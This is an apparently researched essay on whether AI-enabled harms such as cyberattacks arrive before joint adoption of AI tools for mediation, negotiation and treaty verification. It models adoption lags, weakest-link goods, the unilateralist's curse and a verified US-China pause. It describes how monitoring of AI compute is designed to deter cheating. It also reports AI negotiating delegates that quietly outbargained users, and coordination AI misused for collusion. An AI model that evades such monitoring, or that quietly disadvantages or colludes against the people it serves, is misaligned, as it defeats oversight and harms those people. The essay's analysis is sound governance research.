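# Unilateral use of dangerous AI and mutual adoption of AI that helps rivals coordinate

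## Two kinds of AI use and the argument about which comes first

Artificial intelligence can help people harm one another, and it can help them make and keep agreements. These uses differ in how many parties must act before anything happens. Suppose a criminal group obtains an AI model that can find flaws in software. The group has to choose a target, find a flaw with the model, turn the flaw into a working attack, and carry it out. It may do all of this within a week, without the agreement of anyone outside the group.

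Suppose next that a supplier offers two rival governments an AI auditor. It could read the records of each side's data centers, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models, and report whether the other side is keeping to agreed limits. Even if the auditor works perfectly on the day it is offered, each government must first convince itself that its rival has not rigged the system and that it will not leak secrets. Each must then buy it, clear it for use near sensitive machines, get any legal approval its own rules require, and open its data centers to it. Neither government gets an agreement it can check unless both complete these steps.

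Some people infer from this difference that the harms of advanced AI will arrive before its benefits for cooperation between rivals, even if the technology for both is ready at the same time. Whether they are right depends on whether adoption time, technical capability or political will sets the pace.

Both halves of the example have rough counterparts in 2026. In April a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considers powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. They did so on the day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They kept using it, though reportedly not for cybersecurity purposes (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*,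 2026), so the incident is an example of fast access but not of fast harm. On the governments' side, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

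### Terms

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattack or weapons. Examples include finding software flaws and discovering new pathogens. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, gives pathogen discovery as an example of a capability for which the US and China could compare testing methods. Unilateral, or one-party, use requires no consent or action from a rival.

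Defenders often use the same ability. In six days, the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a chain of three flaws that broke through the Chrome browser and ran code on Windows. Google has since fixed all three, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). A defender's discovery can also leak before the flaw is fixed. In *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, Booth (2026) recounts how details of an AI-discovered flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, leaked in October while researchers were still rushing to patch it, and attempted attacks surged.

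Coordinating AI is AI used to negotiate, mediate, monitor or verify agreements between parties that do not trust each other. Verification means checking that a party is following the agreed rules. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) finds it attractive because new tools could make the rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets.

The capability date is the first date on which an AI system can perform a given task well enough for the use in question. The adoption lag is the time from that date until the people who must use the system start using it. Joint adoption means that every party an agreement needs has accepted the same tool or arrangement and begun to use it.

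### What coordinating AI would do

The research organization Forethought has published the fullest descriptions of such tools. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers six technologies, ordered roughly by how achievable they are today. Mediation, negotiation, arbitration and confidential monitoring matter more to rival states than the other two, which are matchmaking between people with common interests and public oversight of institutions.

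Mediation is the most readily available of these tools. An AI mediator would talk briefly and privately with each member of a group of 3 to 300 people, identify where they agree and disagree, propose a statement or next step, and revise it in response to complaints until it had the broadest possible support. Forethought points to two working examples: the Habermas Machine, a 2024 research system that participants found valuable, and the facilitation service Chord. However, the Habermas Machine's users were members of the public rather than states guarding secrets.

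In automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates talk through a neutral mediating system, which can receive confidential facts from each side without passing them on and searches for deals that all sides would welcome. The delegates then bring a proposal back to the people they represent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a small version of this. Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled for them with a budget of $100 each and no human intervention. The models struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

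Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it randomly gave each person a strong or a weaker model. Sellers with the strong model earned $2.68 more on average for the same item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals made by the two models as almost equally fair. A government might conclude that it could get worse deals without noticing if its AI delegate were the weaker one, and so refuse to use delegates at all. These were low-stakes trades for goods such as ping-pong balls and a snowboard, and Forethought judges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today.

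Some obstacles to a deal would remain even with better models. Parties sometimes gain by misleading even a neutral mediator, and a discussion under the forum copy of *defense favoured coordination design sketches* connects this to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, when neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. No bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade between them if both must be free to walk away, both must have reason to be honest, and no outsider pays a subsidy. People in the discussion suggest, without proof, that reputation and repeated dealings may reduce the loss from missed trades. One of them also worries that mediators built on the same class of models would share the same blind spots and biases.

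AI arbitration is already used in real cases. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association trained its system on past construction awards and opened it in November 2025 to two-party disputes that rest on documents alone. The parties check that the system has interpreted their submissions correctly, and a human arbitrator then revises or confirms the result and issues the award. The association has since extended the system to eligible commercial cases. In Forethought's far more ambitious design, AI adjudicators would investigate disputed facts, simulate debate between opposing views and release money from escrow automatically. That design remains a proposal, because current systems cannot reliably weigh conflicting evidence about events in the physical world and nobody can yet demonstrate their neutrality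 to the standard required.

The American tool is also a small, real example of waiting for joint adoption. Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026), a law firm's report, notes that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, in part because both parties must consent to its use. Four months is a short time, and new services often start slowly for other reasons. But this slow start came even though the tool worked and the parties were private firms with no military secrets at stake.

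Of these uses, confidential monitoring matters most for the two governments and their data centers. In Forethought's design, organizations A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then writes a report that gives its conclusions and assesses how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort the result. Both sides receive the report, and the auditor's servers delete A's data, so B learns the answers without seeing the evidence. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) extends the idea to AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak, and to systems that could enforce parts of a treaty.

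This auditor is only a proposal so far, and Forethought calls it technologically difficult because the useful versions may need very high reliability. Forethought suggests, with low confidence, that early applications could include legal, financial and supply-chain audits. Engineers are testing some of the components. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a hardware firm that builds such tools, describes its own pilot on one rack of AI chips and a second company's test racks, which a government-funded team tries to defeat. The aim is to prove narrow claims, such as that a set of chips is only running models and not training them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research, testing and work with the authorities.

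AI that helps rivals coordinate also has dangers. Forethought warns that AI companies could use it to collude against everyone else, and that a small group could use it to plot a coup. Confidential tools would be especially useful to price-fixers and crime rings. Tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents through credible threats, or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them. Forethought still favors building carefully chosen versions because it thinks the benefits are very large and that somebody will build the technology anyway, with less care.

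These abuses complicate the contrast between the attacker and the two governments. Conspirators also need one another's consent, but there are few of them, they already share a goal, and they don't answer to a procurement office or legislature. They could therefore start using a coordination tool long before two rival states could.

### The stages of joint adoption

Forethought expects coordination tools to spread more slowly in diplomacy than in business, because governments respond less to commercial incentives. Confidential monitoring faces a further obstacle because its upfront costs are large and its benefits are widely shared. A tool shared by two governments goes through five stages between being offered and being used.

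1. **Trust in the tool.** Each government's experts satisfy themselves that the system reports accurately, that the rival cannot manipulate it, and that it reveals nothing beyond the agreed answers.
2. **Purchase.** Each government finds the money and signs a contract for the system, or builds its share of it.
3. **Security authorization.** An official in each agency concerned formally accepts the risk of running the system on the agency's networks, a decision that American agencies call an authorization to operate.
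4. **Domestic approval.** Each state gives its final consent to the agreement that the tool serves, which for a treaty means ratification, often after a vote in the legislature.
5. **Routine use.** Staff on both sides learn to run the system, supply it with real data and act on its reports.

The stages can overlap, and an informal arrangement may skip some of them, but joint adoption still begins only when the slowest essential party has finished. Suspicion can also stall the process before anyone has a tool to evaluate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes even preliminary US-China talks on AI safety as vulnerable to concerns over intent, access, verification and security.

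### The argument

Set out in full, the argument that harms come first has five premises.

1. One actor with a dangerous capability is enough to cause mass harm.
2. Coordination between rivals needs every essential party to take part.
3. Attackers have short adoption lags.
4. Governments that must adopt a tool jointly have long adoption lags.
5. No substitute delivers the benefits of coordination without joint adoption.

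Therefore the harms come first, even if the dangerous capability and the coordinating AI have the same capability date.

The number of actors each use requires does not by itself determine which use comes first. A lone attacker may need years, while two frightened governments may act within days. The argument for the order rests on the claims about adoption lag, and the claim about substitutes rules out ways around it. The conclusion doesn't cover how much harm comes first or whether an agreement would have prevented it. For example, a pact between two states about data centers may do little against a criminal group that already has a stolen model.

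Evidence could overturn each premise. The premise that one actor is enough to cause mass harm would be false if that actor needed help from people who can refuse, such as a company that can cut off access to its model, a seller of laboratory materials, or a large skilled team. Repeated cases of groups that had a capable model but failed for lack of such help would be evidence against it.

Coordination needs every essential party almost by definition, but how many parties are essential is an open question. The premise would be much weaker if a useful agreement could begin with one government that limits itself and lets others check, or with a few countries that control the supply of chips. It would also be much weaker if each side could benefit from using coordinating AI on its own. For example, a foreign ministry can use AI to find better proposals without the other side's permission.

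The claim that attackers have short lags can be tested by measuring the time between when a model could first do something harmful and the first attack that used it. Lags of several years across different kinds of attack would falsify the claim. XBOW's six days cannot settle the matter, because they measure how fast skilled researchers built an attack, not how soon criminals would. Actual attacks are better evidence. *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) covers the first known case, in May, of an attacker using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. By November, Google was describing an AI framework that weaponized flaws on its own in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

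Examples of rivals who adopted shared monitoring equipment within weeks or months of its first working would disprove the claim that joint adoption is slow. If delays of many years regularly ended as soon as leaders wanted an agreement, joint adoption would still be slow, but a lack of political will would explain the delays better than procedure would.

The claim about substitutes would fail if one government could get enough assurance by itself, such as from satellites, or could weaken attacks with defenses that don't require a rival's consent. It would also fail if rivals could complete the slow joint steps before the tool existed. Forethought's 2025 paper observes that people can often speed up a beneficial application unilaterally, while delaying a dangerous one may take consensus. That advantage applies to building a tool, but if one side builds a shared auditor alone, the other side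 still has to accept it.

The two kinds of capability may not arrive at the same time. Forethought argues that even small speed-ups could be crucial if they switch the order in which risk-reducing and risk-generating capabilities appear. If governments take longer to adopt tools that require joint adoption than attackers take to adopt dangerous AI, the tools' head start would have to exceed that difference. A six-month lead would matter a good deal if governments took three months longer than attackers, but little if they took five years longer.

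## How many actors each outcome needs

One actor may be enough for an attack, while an agreement between rivals needs all of them to take part. Economists describe this difference with the theory of public goods, which are benefits that everyone in a group shares, regardless of who provided them.

### Weakest-link, best-shot and summation goods

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how people's contributions combine. A summation good depends on the total, as when many countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions. A best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution, so once one laboratory has found a vaccine, it doesn't matter that the others failed. A weakest-link good depends only on the smallest contribution.

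Brooks retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link public good in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant of Anarchia, a low-lying island, builds a dike along their own stretch of shore. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so any extra height on the other dikes is wasted.

Safety from misuse and unanimous agreements are both weakest-link goods, meaning that a single actor can deny them to everyone. If 19 of 20 groups with a dangerous capability refrain from using it, the twentieth can still use it. Likewise, four states cannot conclude a five-party deal if the fifth refuses. The two goods differ in what happens when nobody acts. Safety lasts until somebody breaks it, but an agreement does not exist until every party has acted, so a government can block one by doing nothing.

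An advantage of weakest-link goods is that nobody can enjoy them while leaving the work to others. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which two players can each contribute 1, and each receives 2 if both do. Each then gains 1, while a player who contributes alone loses 1. It is a stable outcome for both players to contribute, but also for neither to. Contributing makes sense only if the other player is more likely than not to contribute. With five players on the same terms, each would need to be about 84% sure of each of the other four, since 0.84⁴ is about one half.

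Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people. As they had predicted, free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. This result is encouraging for governments that both want an agreement, but it has little bearing on misuse, because an attacker doesn't want the good. It is also a reason to worry about who will build coordinating AI. One good design for a shared auditor would serve everybody, which makes it close to a best-shot good, so each government may wait for another to pay for it.

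Brooks objects to the island example because a worried islander can build a dike around their own land. On a square island split evenly between two owners, this takes three units of dike, compared with two along the owner's share of the shore. If the neighbor then dikes the remaining shore, the island has five units where a joint effort would have needed four. Cooperation is cheaper, but the cautious islander can stay dry without it. Similarly, the safety of a government that can defend itself alone depends less on every attacker showing restraint.

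### What the numbers do to the odds

Suppose each of 20 groups has a 2% chance of attacking in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that none attacks is 0.98^20, or 67%, so the chance of at least one attack is 33%. Over five years, that chance rises to 87%. For the yearly chance to fall to 5%, each group's chance would have to fall to about 0.26%.

If each of five states has a 90% chance of accepting a verification tool, the chance that all five accept is 0.9^5, or 59%. With two states, it is 81%. Each of the five states would have to be about 98% likely to accept for the chance that all five accept to reach 90%.

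Independence is a strong assumption, and relaxing it changes both results. Suppose a dangerous model leaks in one year out of ten. Each group's chance of attacking is 11% in such a year and 1% in any other, so the average is still 2%. Suppose also that relations between the states are good with probability 0.9. Each state accepts the tool with probability 0.98 when relations are good and 0.18 when they are bad, so its overall chance of accepting is still 0.9.

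| Outcome | Independent decisions | Partly shared causes | Everyone decides alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 groups attacks in a year | 33% | 25% | 2% |
| All of five states accept | 59% | 81% | 90% |
| Both of two states accept | 81% | 87% | 90% |

Correlation of this kind makes both an attack-free year and a unanimous agreement more likely. The average number of attacks stays at 0.4 a year in every column, but they are concentrated in fewer years. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all 20 groups attack at once, which defenders might find much harder to handle than scattered incidents. Copycats, by contrast, add attacks after the first one without making the first one less likely.

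Rivals can also accept the same design less often than chance would predict, if each government distrusts whatever the other likes. Two states that each accept half of the designs on offer would both accept about a quarter of them if they decided independently. If each rejected exactly what the other accepted, there would be no design that both accepted.

Even with these numbers, if the five states could try again every year with the same 59% chance of agreeing, the agreement would come in an earlier year than the first attack slightly more than half the time. Real governments that refuse once will often refuse again for the same reasons, so this estimate is too high. Still, the result depends on the probabilities at least as much as on the number of actors.

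### Mistakes and malice

The 2% chance of an attack could represent either a well-meaning actor who misjudges the consequences or one who wants to do harm.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes unilateral action by well-meaning actors. In its model, N actors care only about the common good, and each can undertake the same initiative. Each actor's estimate of the initiative's value equals the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful initiative to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

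If an initiative has a true value of −1 and the errors in actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. This happens even though no actor in the model is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth when there are more actors. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

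One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859 and reportedly thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. An AI developer that released a dangerous model because it alone thought the benefits outweighed the risks would make the same kind of mistake.

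When every signatory must ratify a treaty, the curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome. If a treaty's true value to the world were +1 and five states judged it with the same errors as before, all five would ratify it only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example, though they note that some reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good. Rival governments are seldom as public-spirited as the model's actors, so they would have conflicts of interest as well as errors of judgment.

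Well-meaning actors can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, holding a vote, or letting an existing institution decide. They can also require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting alone. In a version of the model where the value of initiatives varies around zero as widely as the errors do, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 1. In 1974, American microbiologists collectively paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the following February could agree on safety guidelines.

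The world might not have been better off if everybody had always followed this advice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and whistleblowers have often brought progress by acting against the views of their peers, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a hard case. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. The formula gives the chance that somebody acts, not the chance that the act does harm, but a deliberate attack with a weapon clearly would.

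In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but in a large population a few would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or to extort others. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If hundreds of them each destroyed a city, civilization might not survive, although none of them could have ended it alone.

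Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

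The economist Robin Hanson was skeptical in an early reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writing that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage over time, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. In 2026, criminals used AI to exploit software flaws. These attacks show small groups gaining a new tool, but they do not yet provide the series Hanson asked for, which would have to measure the damage.

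Voting and sharing evidence can help prevent mistakes, but a vote will not restrain somebody who wants a catastrophe, and evidence about a danger may teach that person how to cause it. Bostrom gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet about the nuclear chain reaction without explaining why, and each explanation spread the secret. Against malice, Bostrom looks mainly to much stronger policing and global governance. Global governance requires states to coordinate, so the danger from a single actor is greatest when states find it hardest to agree.

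### How many parties an agreement needs

An agreement can succeed even if some parties stay out, as long as the right ones join. Treaties on shared global problems vary widely in how many parties they need.

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. Nearly every country had to take part, because an infected country could reinfect its neighbors. In 1960 a conference urged all affected countries to run their campaigns together. Brazil, which had the most cases in the Americas, and many African countries declined to start vaccination programs, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*. Coordination became possible from 1967, when dedicated money let the World Health Organization pay reluctant countries to take part, even where the sums were small.

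The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, began with fewer members than it has now. It took effect on January 1, 1989, less than 16 months after its signing, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. Under *Article 16*, published by UNEP, the UN's environment program, it needed ratification by at least 11 states or regional organizations that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Eleven countries that used little of these chemicals could not have brought the treaty into force by themselves. *An International Climate Success Story*, published by the Climate Leadership Council, an advocacy group, counts 46 initial members, including all the major producers. Ratification became universal only in 2009.

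The treaty gave outsiders reasons to join. *Article 4*, also published by UNEP, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's start. Restrictions on exports and on products containing the chemicals were to follow. A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it was complying anyway.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) explains why a trade ban and a minimum membership work well together. In a simplified version of its model, suppose a country saves 3 units by staying outside a treaty and loses 1 unit for each member that restricts trade with it. The country does better outside if the treaty has two members, but better inside if it has four. The tipping point is three, so a treaty that takes effect only above that number spares its first members the risk of acting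 alone. The paper also cites evidence that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused later ones, a kind of correlation between states' decisions that helps an agreement.

They also tested such arrangements in a laboratory, where players voted on whether to link trade to a public good. Groups tried the link less often when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point than when a single vote could impose it, but they coordinated more reliably and did better overall.

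A minimum membership is not enough by itself. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also took effect only after many countries had ratified it, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) finds that the protocol did little to change behavior. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but its emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target. Barrett argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply, and require substantial change from them, and that fixing one of these often makes another worse. For example, after the United States refused to join, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms in return for ratifying.

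Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its threat of trade restrictions, which members never had to carry out, and partly to payments to developing countries. But the starting conditions were unusually good, because ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the ozone-depleting chemicals were well placed to sell the substitutes.

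Another reason to be careful about applying Montreal to AI is that ozone protection is close to a summation good. Emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, as the OECD notes, so a coalition responsible for two-thirds of consumption can deliver much of the benefit before anyone else joins. But a pact in which the United States and China limit AI for fear of each other needs both countries, because if either stays out, the other loses its main reason for accepting limits.

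A minimum coalition looks more promising where a few countries control something that others need, such as advanced chips. Those countries could agree on rules and supply only countries that accept them. Access to chips would serve the same purpose as trade in chemicals did in the Montreal Protocol. But a large power that depended on those chips could retaliate forcefully. Barrett and Dannenberg show that when outsiders can retaliate, staying out is more likely to be every country's best choice, whatever the others do.

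Coalitions that use no threats or payments tend to be small. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a stable coalition as one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. With the payoffs Barrett and Dannenberg used for the public good in their experiment, a purely voluntary agreement would include exactly three countries, however many there were in the world.

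Counting states can also understate the number of parties who must agree. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines veto players as the individuals or groups whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In Greece, parliament must vote for a change to a law, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the president. An agreement between two governments might therefore need four or more acceptances, depending on whether it requires a vote in the legislature. If two governments are each 90% likely to accept, independently of each other, the chance that both accept is 81%. If one of them instead has three independent veto players, each 90% likely to accept, the chance falls to 66%.

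Yet an extra veto player doesn't always make change harder. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others has no effect, because it will accept any change that they all prefer. A French president from the same majority as parliament adds no obstacle to a government decree, while a president from the opposing camp can block one by refusing to sign it. When President Mitterrand did so, the opposing majority got around his veto by passing the same measures through parliament as laws. A party that controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and always voted together, would count as one veto player instead of three. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that both the number of veto players and the distance between their views matter. A crisis that brings their views closer together can therefore make an agreement possible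 without removing anyone's veto.

Governments can also change who has a veto. In 1987 the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting among ministers in what is now the European Union. Ministers had customarily decided by unanimity. Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of new pieces of legislation and the completion of the single market within five years. Majority voting would not remove either veto if there were only two rivals, because a majority of two requires both.

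### Attacks and agreements of mixed type

Some attacks need many people. Bostrom considers a nuclear bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and doubts it would quite threaten civilization. If the same team could make a germ capable of killing billions, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years by default.

An attack by such a team is itself a weakest-link project, because one person who backs out, talks to the police or botches the work can end it. If each of the five has a 50% chance of carrying out their part, the team succeeds about 3% of the time. But preventing every attack requires every team to fail, and with 20 independent teams of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. AI could matter most here by replacing accomplices. If it did the work of three members perfectly, a single team's chance of success would rise from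 3% to 25%, even if the other two were no more reliable than before.

Bostrom describes a vulnerability that needs no attacker, in which a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. This might have happened with greenhouse gases if the climate had been far more sensitive to them. An AI equivalent would be thousands of firms each being slightly careless about safety. One firm's restraint or recklessness would hardly matter, so the contrast between a lone attacker and a slow coalition doesn't apply.

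Agreements have mixed forms too. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) discusses "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution counts most but the others also count. Shared monitoring of cyberattacks is probably one. A country that reports nothing leaves a gap that attackers can exploit, but the other members still learn from one another's reports and can start before every country has joined.

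## Capability date, adoption lag and deadline

The number of actors affects timing as well as odds. Harm becomes possible at the dangerous capability's date plus the shortest lag of any attacker. Coordination becomes possible at the coordinating AI's capability date plus the longest lag of any party that the agreement needs. Coordination therefore comes first only if:

head start of the coordinating AI > longest government lag − shortest attacker lag

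The head start is how long the coordinating AI's capability date precedes the dangerous AI's. If both dates fall on the same day, the head start is zero, and every government must finish adopting the coordinating AI before the first attacker finishes adopting the dangerous AI.

Harm that is possible may still not happen for years, and an agreement that starts after the first attack can prevent later ones. It therefore helps to estimate a deadline as well as a capability date. The deadline is the last date on which an agreement could start and still serve its purpose. One possible deadline is the date when AI research becomes automated, because a secret program might then pull ahead very quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately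 slow down. Governments that began adopting a verifier in December 2026 and needed 30 months would miss a 2027 deadline by at least about a year and a half.

### The fastest attacker and the slowest government

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that every attacker and government has an average lag of 24 months, and that the lags are independent and exponentially distributed. Each then has about a 4% chance of finishing in the next month, however long it has already been trying.

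On average, the fastest of 20 attackers then takes 24/20, or 1.2 months, and the slower of two governments takes 24 × (1 + 1/2), or 36 months. With five governments, the first finishes after an average of 24/5 months, the second after another 24/4, and so on until the last, which takes another 24, for a total of about 55 months.

The gap is almost three years even though governments are no slower than attackers on average. If both capabilities arrive together, the chance that both governments finish before any of the 20 attackers is 1 in 231. With only one attacker, it would be 1 in 3.

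The exponential distribution overstates how fast attackers succeed, because it lets somebody succeed almost at once. If everyone instead needs at least 6 months, plus a random delay averaging 18, the average lag is still 24 months, but the fastest attacker now takes 6.9 months and the slower government 33. Such a minimum seems more plausible for an attack that needs laboratory work than for one that needs only software, given that XBOW built its attack on Chrome in six days. Extra attackers also matter less if they are all waiting for the same event, such as the leak of a particular model.

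### Stages in sequence and in parallel

A government's lag is the time it takes to complete the stages of joint adoption. The times for stages done in sequence add up, while stages done in parallel take as long as the slowest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government needs 12 months to test a verifier, 6 to buy it, 9 to authorize it, 12 to get the agreement through the legislature and 3 to train staff. In sequence, these take 42 months. If the legislature debates the agreement while officials buy and authorize the verifier, the total falls to 12 + 15 + 3, or 30 months. A faster legislature would then save no time, because buying and authorizing the verifier would still take 15 months.

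Suppose the coordinating AI works at month 0, and one government takes 30 months to adopt it while its rival takes 42. The dangerous capability arrives at month 12, and the fastest attacker needs 2 months to use it. Harm becomes possible at month 14 and coordination at month 42, which is 28 months later. If the governments cut their adoption lags to 10 and 13 months, coordination becomes possible at month 13, one month before harm does.

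Both governments have to shorten their adoption lags for the agreement to start by the deadline. If only the faster one cuts its lag, from 30 months to 10, the agreement still starts at month 42. If only the slower one does, from 42 months to 13, the agreement starts at month 30, 16 months after the deadline.

Faster AI progress could undo the improvement. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If a doubled pace halved the interval between the two capabilities in the example, the dangerous one would arrive at month 6 and harm would become possible at month 8. Faster research does not by itself make a legislature vote sooner, so governments that were ready at month 13 would be late again.

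### When a small speed-up changes the order

Forethought's claim about small speed-ups holds when harm and coordination would arrive at nearly the same time. In the example with lags of 10 and 13 months, delivering the coordination tool two months late would eliminate its one-month lead. With lags of 30 and 42 months, delivering it six months early would not change which comes first.

The claim is stronger if there are many dangerous capabilities instead of one. If a new one appeared every three months, an agreement that started six months earlier would come before two more of them. Forethought also notes that when AI is advancing quickly, a small difference in time can mean a large difference in capability.

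Forethought finds it hard to imagine such efforts bringing a key application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become feasible. It thinks the time they could gain may be only weeks or months for applications with obvious commercial value, and many months or even years for those with weaker incentives. Tools for treaties probably belong in the second group, since they have few customers.

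Some of Forethought's proposed methods bring the capability date forward, for example by collecting specialized training data and designing performance tests. Others shorten the adoption lag, for example by building a good interface, earning trust and preparing important institutions to adopt a tool as soon as it works. In the invented example, the second kind could save much more time, because the tool already works at month 0 and the slower government takes another 42 months to adopt it.

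### How an agreement can run out of time

Starting before the deadline may not be enough, because an agreement can become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause during which two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, and the pause is meant to last 36 months. Several inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China.

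In the model, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year.

The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed work. At the start of the pause it is 12 months, twice the six-month lead. Ideas that spread from the leader provide 81% of the follower's initial progress, but they contribute less as the gap closes, so the follower relies more on its own slower research. In a simplified version with a constant speed of research, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month and u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own progress at the start. With u = 3.9 and δ = 13.2%, this gives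 12 months.

A follower that cheats later in the pause has more chips to use, so it catches up faster even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts cheating after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. In Gan's main example, the restart time is zero, so the window at first equals the full 12 months.

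Monitoring has to catch enough cheating within this window to deter it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but only 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating stops paying once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. With a 12-month window, monitoring that would take 31 months on average to find a violation is enough. A shorter window requires faster and more expensive monitoring.

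Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed prices, 1.5 buys monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a violation. Such monitoring reaches a 32% chance of success only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

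| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
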